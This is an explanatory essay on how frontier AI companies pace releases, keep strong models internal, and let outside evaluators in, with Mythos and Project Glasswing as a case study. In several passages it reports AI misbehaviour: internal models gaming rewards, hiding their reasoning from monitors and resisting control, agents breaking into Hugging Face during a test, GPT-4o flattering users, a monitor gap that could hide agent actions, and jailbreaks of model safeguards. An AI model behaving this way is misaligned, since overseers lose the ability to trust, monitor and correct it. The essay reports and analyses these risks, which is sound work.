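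Models count as "highly capable" if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress is running at twice the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI, plausibly because of automation, and looks likely to accelerate further. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speedup is very close to that twofold threshold. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic activated part of the policy in November, just before its stock-market listing.

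Many outsiders thought that Anthropic had broken its word. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, on the blog thezvi, that some now considered any laboratory's safety commitments worthless, and asked why anyone else should make a promise that Anthropic could not. Anthropic concedes in the policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before anything had tested it. In its favour, a company that doubts it could keep a promise does better to say so in advance than to break the promise in a crisis. That may be little comfort to people who joined or supported the company because of the old promise.

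Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode listed version 3.0 among the reasons to doubt what Anthropic stands for. Amodei answered with a list of sacrifices the company had made, such as delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China (discussed in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi). The two lists are compatible, because Anthropic has often made sacrifices that it chose at the time, but in February 2026 it dropped an obligation to make one that it might not want to make.

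The new policy also adds a requirement that Anthropic publish regular reports on the risks of its models, and outside reviewers examine some of these reports. Anthropic also sets itself public safety goals, which it describes as less than hard commitments. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it reached one of these goals in October 2026, almost three months early, by building an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards on biological weapons. The goal was to match the combined findings of the outsiders it pays to look for such gaps.

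### The oil company that promises to act later

Both companies' policies leave the hardest decision to the company's later judgement. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander criticized this kind of promise to act later by comparing OpenAI to an oil company.

Alexander admits that the comparison is unfair in one way, because warming does more harm with every fraction of a degree, while AI may be harmless until it reaches a certain level. A company could therefore have good reason to carry on now and change later. He answers that even harmless chatbots leave less time, because the money and research that go into them bring the dangerous level closer. Forecasters on the website Metaculus had recently moved their date for superintelligence from about 2043 to 2031. If they were right (Alexander suspected an overreaction), people working on alignment had lost 12 of the 20 years they thought they had.

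He also applied OpenAI's argument about adaptation to its own releases. He argued that a company that wanted society to adapt would release one system, wait until people had adapted to it and researchers had learned all they could from it, and only then release another. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November, helped Microsoft launch a chatbot in February, and was about to announce GPT-4. He wrote that nobody thought society had even partly adapted to any of them.

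OpenAI could fairly reply that a promise about unknown facts has to be conditional. In 2023 nobody knew which ability would become dangerous first, or when. A company that promised to stop at a fixed date or model size would very likely have stopped too early or too late. Anthropic wrote specific tests into its first policy, and about a year later it dropped several of them because its methods had changed.

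But a company can promise to act under certain conditions and define those conditions in advance, rather than judge later whether they have been met. Alexander wanted the clause about helping a rival to specify who decides that the rival's chance of success is better than even, what counts as AGI, and which projects are careful enough to deserve help. He thought this would make the clause more like an oil company's legally binding promise to change course when warming passes exactly 1.5 degrees. He set himself a reminder to check in March 2024 whether anything had come of it. By then OpenAI had published the first Preparedness Framework, which set triggers for dangerous abilities, but the clause about rivals still had only its rough trigger from 2018.

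### What makes a promise credible

Alexander's questions are about the trigger. A promise is also easier to believe if someone other than the company judges whether it was broken, and if breaking it carries a real penalty. A company that cares only about its own interests will break a promise when the gain is larger than the penalty multiplied by the chance that anyone can prove the breach. If a vague trigger leaves only a one-in-five chance of proof, the penalty has to be more than five times the gain.

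OpenAI kept one promise that was easy to check, monitored by the attorneys general and potentially enforceable in court. The 2025 agreements required the Foundation to have, within a year, a second director besides Zico Kolter who did not also sit on the company's board. On 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whose arguments for gradual development OpenAI's defenders often rely on. (California's text refers to a "current" director, which Christiano was not when OpenAI signed it, but Delaware's wording plainly allows a newcomer.) Even a hostile scorecard, the *OpenAI Report Card*, accepts that the appointment met the requirement, but it objects that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sit on both boards.

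Anthropic's promise to pause had a fairly clear trigger, at least at first. But Anthropic decided whether a model had reached it, and could rewrite the policy as long as it published the new version. Breaking the promise would have done some damage to its reputation, while keeping it might have meant losing its place at the front of the industry. Anthropic drew a lot of criticism when it changed the promise, but its revenue kept rising steeply.

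The comparison makes outside enforcement look somewhat more effective than it is, because appointing a director costs almost nothing, while pausing a frontier model could cost billions. A court might have had much more trouble holding Anthropic to its pledge than holding OpenAI to a required number of directors. OpenAI also kept its promise to let bad behaviour block a launch when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, although it was the only judge of that promise and faced no clear penalty for ignoring it. Companies sometimes keep expensive promises because their leaders believe in them or fear what an accident would do, but outsiders have less reason to count on that than on enforcement.

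Most of the evidence that even a good judge needs is inside the company, where employees currently see far more than any embedded evaluator. Resignations by safety staff can therefore serve as a rough warning. The clearest example that concerns a definite promise is Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024. The company had announced in July 2023 that it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning superintelligence, and Leike co-led the team responsible. When he left, he wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman replied that Leike was right that OpenAI had a lot more to do, and that the company was committed to doing it. OpenAI dissolved the team that month. It had never published how much of the 20% the team received.

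## What can outsiders see when the strongest models stay inside companies?

Releasing a model lets outsiders gather some of the evidence about it themselves. Anyone with an account can test it without asking the developer's permission or agreeing with the developer about what counts as a fault. A security firm can check whether the model writes working attacks, and a teacher can check whether it passes an exam. Legislators who have used a model depend less on the developer's description of it. If developers kept every model private, most people would learn how advanced the technology is from announcements and leaks.

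This openness argument for early release is strongest when the weights are public too. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists model assessments from March 2023 to September 2026, only three of which METR made without company involvement. All three covered models with public weights, from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. METR assessed OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in partnership with the companies, even though anyone could buy access to most of those models.

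Outsiders can sometimes test a model that hasn't been released. OpenAI has given independent groups early versions of its models since GPT-4, and it had them check GPT-5 for scheming, deception and the ability to plan laboratory work, among other things. A release also lets people the developer did not pick test the model.

But these testers see only the finished product. In April 2025, ChatGPT's users could tell that GPT-4o was flattering them, but only OpenAI could find out that a training signal based on users' ratings had probably helped cause it. Users also can't see a company's internal test results or test a stronger model that the company has kept for its own staff.

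### How far ahead are the private models?

Companies had private models long before 2026. The Indian Express reports that METR identified one at Anthropic that dated from 2022. Outsiders usually hear about such a model when its developer chooses to mention it.

Anthropic did so in August 2026, when its risk report described a "Model 2" that staff used heavily for coding, agentic work and data generation. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company had seen a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, though the jump was smaller than from Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier that year. It had no plans to release the model, and called it one of many exploratory versions it routinely trains.

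The other dated examples come from mathematics. On 8 September, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model more powerful than Astra had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems (Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). In November, a mathematician at Anthropic, with help from an unreleased version of Claude, presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed (Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*).

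These proofs show that the private models are very strong, but are a poor measure of the gap between private and public models. A company can use far more computing power on one famous problem than it would sell to a customer for a few dollars, so some of the gap may come from the extra computing power rather than a better model.

METR's study of Anthropic allows a rough estimate in months. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. All three were better than any model the public had seen, writes Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* If so, when METR's study ended on 29 October, the public was at least three months behind Anthropic's own staff. At the doubled pace that METR estimated, those three months were worth about six at the old rate. (METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times gives roughly four to nine.)

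That is a minimum for one company at one date. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November, which may have closed part of the gap, but outsiders can't tell how much. Public models are easy to compare. In mid-November, according to figures Zvi Mowshowitz gives, the best ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were within four points of each other on an index compiled by the firm Artificial Analysis. No outsider has scored the private models on that index. Outsiders have even less evidence about OpenAI than about Anthropic, since a single proof doesn't show when the company finished training the model or how widely its staff use it.

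Keeping models internal also affects what outsiders believe about the pace of progress. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at the public models could argue that Anthropic made a single jump at Mythos and otherwise progressed at the same rate as before. Adding the internal models makes that argument untenable and raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to about 1.9. Even people who follow every release closely could therefore have missed part of the acceleration, which counts against the claim that early release teaches society where the technology stands.

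### What can go wrong inside

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, described the dangers of internal deployment in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by Charlotte Stix, Matteo Pistillo and colleagues. They expected companies to use their best models for AI research first, because a private lead is most valuable there. They then described two ways this could go badly.

The first is loss of control. A model that does AI research has access to the company's code, its computing power and perhaps the systems that train and monitor other models. If it had aims its developers did not intend, it could weaken the safeguards or pass those aims on to its successor. Each generation would then do more of the research with fewer people checking it, and progress could speed up a great deal before anyone outside the company noticed.

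The second danger is that a company, even one whose private AI does exactly what it is told, could build up economic or political power much faster than rivals, courts or voters could respond, because they would not know it was happening. Stix and colleagues recommended that companies extend their safety policies to internal use, restrict which people and AI systems may use the strongest models and for what, and share some of this information with governments.

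The conditions for the first danger now largely exist. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase (The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks*). The Hugging Face break-in began in a company's internal test, and it showed that agents inside a company can reach outsiders whether or not the model is for sale. But nobody has shown that a private model has deliberately passed hidden aims on to a successor, and no developer is known to have used a secret model to seize power. Such cases would be hard to discover, so the absence of known ones is only weakly reassuring.

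On 24 November 2026, Axios published a report based on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Daily Sabah's summary, they had two main concerns. The first was that reinforcement learning, which rewards models for passing tests, can teach advanced models to game the rewards and get around restrictions. The second was that the most advanced internal models increasingly concealed their reasoning or gave explanations designed to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some sources described tests in which the systems had been difficult or at times impossible to keep under control, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*.

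Some of the staff thought the problems could be fixed, some wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Some feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe, and that Anthropic might delay or withhold models even if doing so hurt the company.

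Axios' sources were anonymous, and readers can't examine the tests they described. Still, the companies did not dispute the descriptions in the responses the press reported, and Altman had said in August that OpenAI's unreleased models were misaligned to varying degrees (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). Anthropic is also right about internal models, because holding back a release keeps a dangerous model away from criminals and careless customers but doesn't stop it from deceiving its own developer. It also excludes outside testers who might have caught the problem.

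### Reports that companies write about themselves

Outsiders learn about private models mainly from developers' own safety reports, which can be frank. Anthropic's August report was 186 pages long, and without it the public might not have heard of Model 2 for months.

METR judged that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 report did not support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had found that people answer such surveys inaccurately. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the section also drew heavily on internal tests and monitoring that Anthropic had not published, so an ordinary reader could not have checked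 them.

Amodei concedes that a company chooses what its own reports contain. In his second essay on pacing, he wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution", and he called for independent audits of risk reports. Mowshowitz supports the audits but doubts that any reporting requirements could stop a determined company from gaming them. He would be more reassured if the proposal specified who chooses the auditor and what happens when a report is bad.

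### What the law makes companies disclose

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is unusual in directly addressing companies' internal use of their own models. Its main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train models with more than a set amount of computing. These developers must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of that risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set.

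The public can't read those summaries, because California exempts them from its public records law. California requires a developer to publish a report on a new frontier model only when it makes the model available to others. A company could therefore use a model like Model 2 internally for a year and have to publish only its general framework, not a report on the model.

The incident-reporting rules have a similar gap. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But losing control of a model counts only if somebody is killed or hurt. A model deceiving its developer to escape controls also counts, provided the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to bring it out. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so whether it qualified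 depends on how one reads the deception rule.

Mowshowitz also points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. He takes this as a sign that companies will prepare one document for the law and another that they really use. A more innocent explanation is that a company that can be fined for breaking its framework has good reason to put only firm duties in it. In either case, the enforceable document may be less informative than the other.

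Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models when they put it on the European market. The report has to describe how the company uses the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, list the versions in internal use and explain how their safeguards differ. This is more detail than California requires, but officials receive it only when the company brings the model to market. The code may not apply at all to a model that a company never sells in Europe.

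Incident reports give outsiders some of the missing information, though usually late. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which its models went beyond the boundaries of a test. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since sued the company, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). The lawsuit may make records public that no disclosure law would have.

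### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company was following its own safety rules, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic committed to the plan immediately, and Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. The plan is somewhat weaker than bank supervision, because a company could ask its evaluators to leave and a bank cannot.

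Anthropic has come closer to the promise. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessors. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, though it can redact limited material, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture (CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*). METR may say publicly what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether METR thinks the removal was justified. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues. Evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access still need its permission to publish.

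METR's report of 5 November on the pace of Anthropic's research shows what such access can achieve. In August, Anthropic had said it did not believe AI was yet speeding up its work enough to produce two years of progress in one, the threshold at which its policy requires tighter security and monitoring. It invited METR to investigate the claim. After eleven weeks of work, METR's best guess was that AI had about doubled the pace of research. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who was not on the team, read the report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Outsiders had never before been able to challenge a frontier developer on a question like this.

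The study began two months before the October announcement. Its terms let METR publish its overall conclusions about risk but not the key evidence that Anthropic redacted. METR said much of that evidence was open to several plausible interpretations, so the public had to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal. This ambiguity makes the redactions a bigger problem, because another expert looking at the same evidence might have reached a different number.

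Access at OpenAI has been narrower. Two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit had six days on site, over three visits, for the Hugging Face investigation, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

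In a second, deeper exercise from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's agents, with access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They found several weaknesses, including one that could have hidden many of an agent's actions from the monitor. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary in October. Under the agreement, METR and Redwood could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted (The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*).

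On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four groups.

| Assessor | What it will examine at OpenAI | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months; OpenAI approves in advance which staff it can interview |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers one run at first, which is less than METR had proposed |
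| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models that are only in internal use |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

These pilots are all worth doing, and no law forced OpenAI to allow them. But Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that they are not what Altman promised. They are short, and none checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which was the first job Amodei had given to embedded evaluators. The limit on Transluce matters most for private models, because it keeps the results secret and outsiders have no other way to test those models.

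The rules about employees also limit what assessors can learn. If someone at OpenAI whom the company has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what staff tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm, Apollo may say so. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages, and said that employees "help you find your blind spots" (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)).

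Staff also had reason to be careful, because OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly while working with outsiders. One of them, Mikita Balesni, had helped write Apollo's 2025 report on internal deployment. He recalled that when he asked colleagues why auditors were still negotiating for access that Altman had already promised in public, he got no good answer. OpenAI replied to its critics that embedded assessments have no settled standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

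Other outsiders examined private models before the embedded evaluators did. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot study of the risks from agents inside the companies (METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*). Such studies cover a few weeks. Models 2, 3 and 4 finished training within about four months, so a yearly study could miss several generations.

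### Does openness help thieves and rivals?

Companies have real reasons to keep some things secret. Thieves want model weights, and people who want to misuse a model could exploit details of how its monitoring fails. If Anthropic described how it speeds up its research, rivals could copy its methods, and then everybody would move faster, including developers who take fewer precautions. Companies also fear that evaluators working inside them might take what they learn to a competitor.

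OpenAI and Anthropic are making a related case in Washington against powerful open-weight models, and would gain commercially if lawmakers restricted such models. Researchers and startups respond that broad access is essential for competition and scientific progress (Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026)). The companies' concern is serious because nobody can recall weights after publication. But it is a concern about releasing the model itself, and has little bearing on whether a company should disclose that a model exists and what it can do.

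The strength of the case for secrecy depends on the information. The details of a weakness in a monitoring system should stay private at least until the developer has fixed it. A rule that stops evaluators from saying that something is missing is much harder to defend, because a thief learns almost nothing from a statement that OpenAI removed a passage.

Knowing that a stronger model exists may help rivals, as OpenAI's preview of o1 perhaps helped DeepSeek. But OpenAI willingly revealed such a model when it had proved a famous theorem. Anthropic let METR publish the months in which Anthropic finished training three private models, along with an estimate of how fast they were improving. OpenAI has since released figures over time for its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text. If companies can disclose that much voluntarily, they could also report regularly which private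 models their staff use, how these score on common tests, and what has gone wrong with them.

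## What are the alternatives to early general release?

A developer that doubts the wisdom of giving everyone its newest model has four main alternatives.

| Course | What people learn | Who is exposed to harm | What rivals learn | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted release | How chosen users get on with the model; less about ordinary misuse | Those users, and anyone harmed through them | That such a model is possible, with less chance to copy its answers | Rivals catch up before defenders finish; vetting or safeguards fail |
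| Private building, release at the end | What the developer's own staff notice | Few people at first, then everyone at once | Very little, unless news leaks | The first public step is huge, and a fault nobody foresaw comes with it |
| Results or narrower tools | Whether the results hold up; little about the model | People who rely on the results | What the model can achieve | Nobody checks the results for the property that turns out to matter |
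| Halt | More about existing models, and nothing direct about stronger ones | People who would have benefited from stronger models | Nothing new | Somebody carries on training |

Restricted release has much the best record to judge, because Anthropic tried it in 2026 with a model that many people wanted.

### Why Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the model as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Within weeks it had found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human guidance. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another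 was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

Anthropic attributed these abilities to the model's general skill at coding and reasoning. That made them hard to remove without making the model worse at the work customers would pay for.

The company expected other developers to have similar models before long, and some of them to be less careful. It therefore gave the model to defenders first, a defensive head start intended to let them repair their software before attackers had anything comparable. OpenAI had also hoped to give society time to prepare when it held back GPT-2 in 2019, but people could do little to prepare for better fake news articles. Time is more useful to a company that has a list of vulnerabilities in its own software, because it can fix them.

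Anthropic gave access to Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing. Its 11 outside launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software could also use the model. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to groups that work on the security of open-source software. Google and Microsoft develop their own AI models, so the restricted release still gave some competitors access.

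### What defenders did with the time

They found far more flaws than they could fix. Anthropic's update of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws (those rated high or critical). Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had helped it find in a previous version. These large companies were repairing their own products and could release the fixes themselves.

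Open-source software was a harder case, because volunteers maintain much of it. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 of these projects itself. By 22 May it had got this far with the serious flaws:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Flaws the model rated as serious | 6,202 |
| Of those, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Serious flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Reported flaws known to be patched | 75 |

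The 530 include some that maintainers asked to receive before anyone had checked them. Serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, counts 1,596 reports of flaws of every severity sent to 281 projects, and only 97 confirmed patches, or about 6%.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, on his blog Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the programme a fantastic piece of public relations. He found it strange that almost nothing had been patched, and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of publishing details. Some of this is normal, because security researchers usually keep a flaw secret for 90 days so that its owner can fix it, and most of that period had still to run. But Schneier is right that outsiders could not check the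 totals. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. That may be true for simple flaws, since Anthropic itself says that many public models can find large numbers of them. It is harder to defend for whole attacks, because no earlier model had completed AISI's simulated 32-step break-in.

A head start protects people from a flaw only if someone fixes it and users install the fix before attackers catch up. Finding flaws faster adds little once maintainers are overwhelmed. At that point, money and staff for patching might have done more good than giving another hundred organisations access.

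### How long the head start lasted

In April, Anthropic guessed that another company would take six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking skills. Within a month, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed the 32-step attack in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Mythos Preview had completed it in 3 of 10, which is not a meaningful difference. But OpenAI had put strict safeguards on its public models and gave looser versions only to vetted defenders. Attackers did not gain a free equivalent of Mythos that month, although Anthropic's forecast about rivals was badly wrong.

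The more important date is when a comparable model becomes available to download, beyond its developer's control. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best downloadable models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The downloadable models were also cheaper to run. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether they would match the recent jump by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

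On 14 August the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it said it would release openly about two weeks later, after finishing its security checks. According to Z.ai's own figures, reported in CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding flaws, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. It scored 54.4% on turning flaws into working attacks, well behind Mythos 5's 78.0%.

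Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) then examined the released model. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, they judged that, like Mythos Preview, it was strong at building complete attacks without help. Simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has reason to stress the danger. Barry's independent estimate for the research group Epoch AI, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, is a little more reassuring. It places GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. If counted back from GLM-5.3's release, that was before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

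Defenders therefore had roughly five months between the announcement and the release of a similar downloadable model. That is enough time for a company to fix its own code and for a volunteer to write many patches that take two weeks each, but it is short for hospitals and water companies that install updates slowly.

### How access widened, and what the delay cost

On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and health care (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It said that hundreds of thousands of organisations and people would probably need such tools, but that, as far as it knew, no developer yet had safeguards strong enough for a general release.

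A week later, Anthropic made a general release. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the public version, Fable 5, had safeguards against hacking and some biological questions, while Mythos 5 went to users who already had Mythos Preview. The last tests may have finished that week, but the two statements came uncomfortably close together, and outsiders had no agreed standard for checking the second.

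Anthropic had at least planned a sensible way to develop the safeguards, by trying them first on a weaker Claude Opus model that it was releasing to everyone. This is iterative deployment applied to safeguards, since public use helps to test them on a model that could do less harm if they failed.

Days after the release, the White House used export controls to shut down both models. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #173*, the administration blamed a way around Fable's safeguards that Amazon had told it about, and complained that Dario Amodei had explained why no shutdown was necessary instead of carrying one out. The government later let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations.

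By late November, Anthropic had settled on offering one model with two kinds of access. *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. The public gets it with safeguards, and vetted security teams and life scientists can apply for fuller access. On one test of scientific work, the model scored 74.6% with the safeguards and 75.3% without them, so most customers lose little.

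Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026) reports that Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February and made them generally available in June. In October, Amodei said that by waiting the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This is plausible, but the loss is hard to measure. Ordinary testing would have taken some of those four months, and OpenAI had nearly matched the model's hacking skills by the end of April anyway. Waiting also protected part of the lead. Reason's *AI Companies Learn the Word No* points out that it slows copying, because rivals can't train on a model's answers without access to them.

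The same article, which broadly praises Anthropic's restraint, calls Project Glasswing a cartel. The largest technology companies got the best security tool months before their smaller competitors, and a company that sells AI chose who was safe enough to have it. Z.ai makes this complaint too, arguing that small security teams and open-source developers need such tools as much as big firms do. Both Z.ai and Anthropic have commercial motives. Letting an outside body choose the recipients would address most of the objection, and Anthropic suggested in April that an independent organisation might eventually take over work of this kind.

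Google also gave Gemini 4 Argon only a limited first release in 2026, so more than one company has now used restricted release, although the restrictions tend to be temporary. This approach suits dangers that defenders can reduce by fixing a list of flaws. It would do much less about a model that flatters lonely people, because the vetted users of a security programme would be poorly placed to notice the harm and would have nothing to patch.

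### Safe Superintelligence's "straight shot"

A developer could instead release nothing until it has built safe superintelligence. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024 to take this approach. They described it as the first "straight-shot" laboratory, with safe superintelligence as its only goal and product. They planned to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, and said that having nothing to sell in the meantime would free the company from short-term commercial pressure.

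The plan avoids several problems that critics see in OpenAI's strategy. A company with no customers has no launch date to meet and cannot lose users to a rival while it runs more tests. Competitors also cannot query its models. The company could still develop AI in small steps by building and studying a long series of modest systems.

A developer that delays release gives up the public adaptation and outside feedback that early release is meant to provide. Its investors also have to pay for years of work without sales. Safe Superintelligence raised about $3 billion on those terms, which shows that a famous founder can raise money this way, though the largest developers spend far more.

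Sutskever had moved some way towards gradual release by November 2025, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked about the plan. He still saw merit in avoiding the daily competition of the market, but said the company might change course because timelines might turn out to be long and because there was great value in having powerful AI out in the world where people could see its effects. He now put more weight on releasing AI incrementally and in advance, because people find it very hard to imagine systems that do not yet exist, and they are persuaded less by an essay about future AI than by a working system. He added that even a straight shot would end in a gradual release, so the choice was about what to release first.

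This is a notable concession from the person best placed to defend the plan, but it is mainly about public understanding. It is a clearer argument for showing people strong AI, perhaps through demonstrations or a restricted release, than for selling every new model to everyone.

During the 2026 debate over pacing, a column in Observer proposed a milder version of the idea. It argued that companies should keep developing AI at full speed and slow down only its release, just as drug companies make dangerous compounds in the laboratory but cannot sell them without proof of safety. The comparison works well for misuse by customers, but it fits poorly for a model that can act on its own, because such a model can do harm before release. OpenAI's agents broke into another company during an internal test. Development without release also widens the gap between what a company uses privately and what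 anyone else knows about. Drug companies also give a new drug to a few volunteers, then to larger groups under observation, before selling it, which is closer to restricted release than to a straight shot.

### Publishing the results and keeping the model

OpenAI named this option in 2025 for models too risky to share. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is a familiar example from a much safer field. In 2022 DeepMind and a European research institute published predictions for about 200 million proteins. A biologist could look one up without running the system at all. (DeepMind had also published AlphaFold's code, so it was not keeping the system secret.)

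Anthropic did something similar with Mythos Preview. Most of the volunteers who maintained the open-source projects it scanned had no access to the model, but they received reports about bugs in their code. In mathematics, OpenAI and Anthropic have announced proofs by models that they had not released. In both cases, the recipients could use the model's output but couldn't use the model for other purposes.

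This works best when checking a result is much easier than producing it and the checker knows what to look for. A computer can check a formal proof. A bug report takes an expert's time, but the expert can reproduce the bug, and 90.6% of the reports that people had checked by May were real. Checkers would miss the danger in a result like John Wentworth's imaginary fusion generator, which works as promised but would also work well as a bomb. A strong model might also produce a drug, an economic plan or the design of its own successor, and the successor's design would be very hard to check for a hidden fault.

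The safety of a narrow tool depends partly on how its developer makes it narrow. AlphaFold cannot write a phishing email because it was trained only to predict protein shapes. Fable 5 is a general model with safeguards on top, so anyone who gets past them can use the general model. A narrow tool can also be dangerous if it is built for hacking. CNA reports that the Chinese security firm 360 said in June that its specialised system for finding security flaws was as capable as Mythos, though nobody outside the firm had confirmed this.

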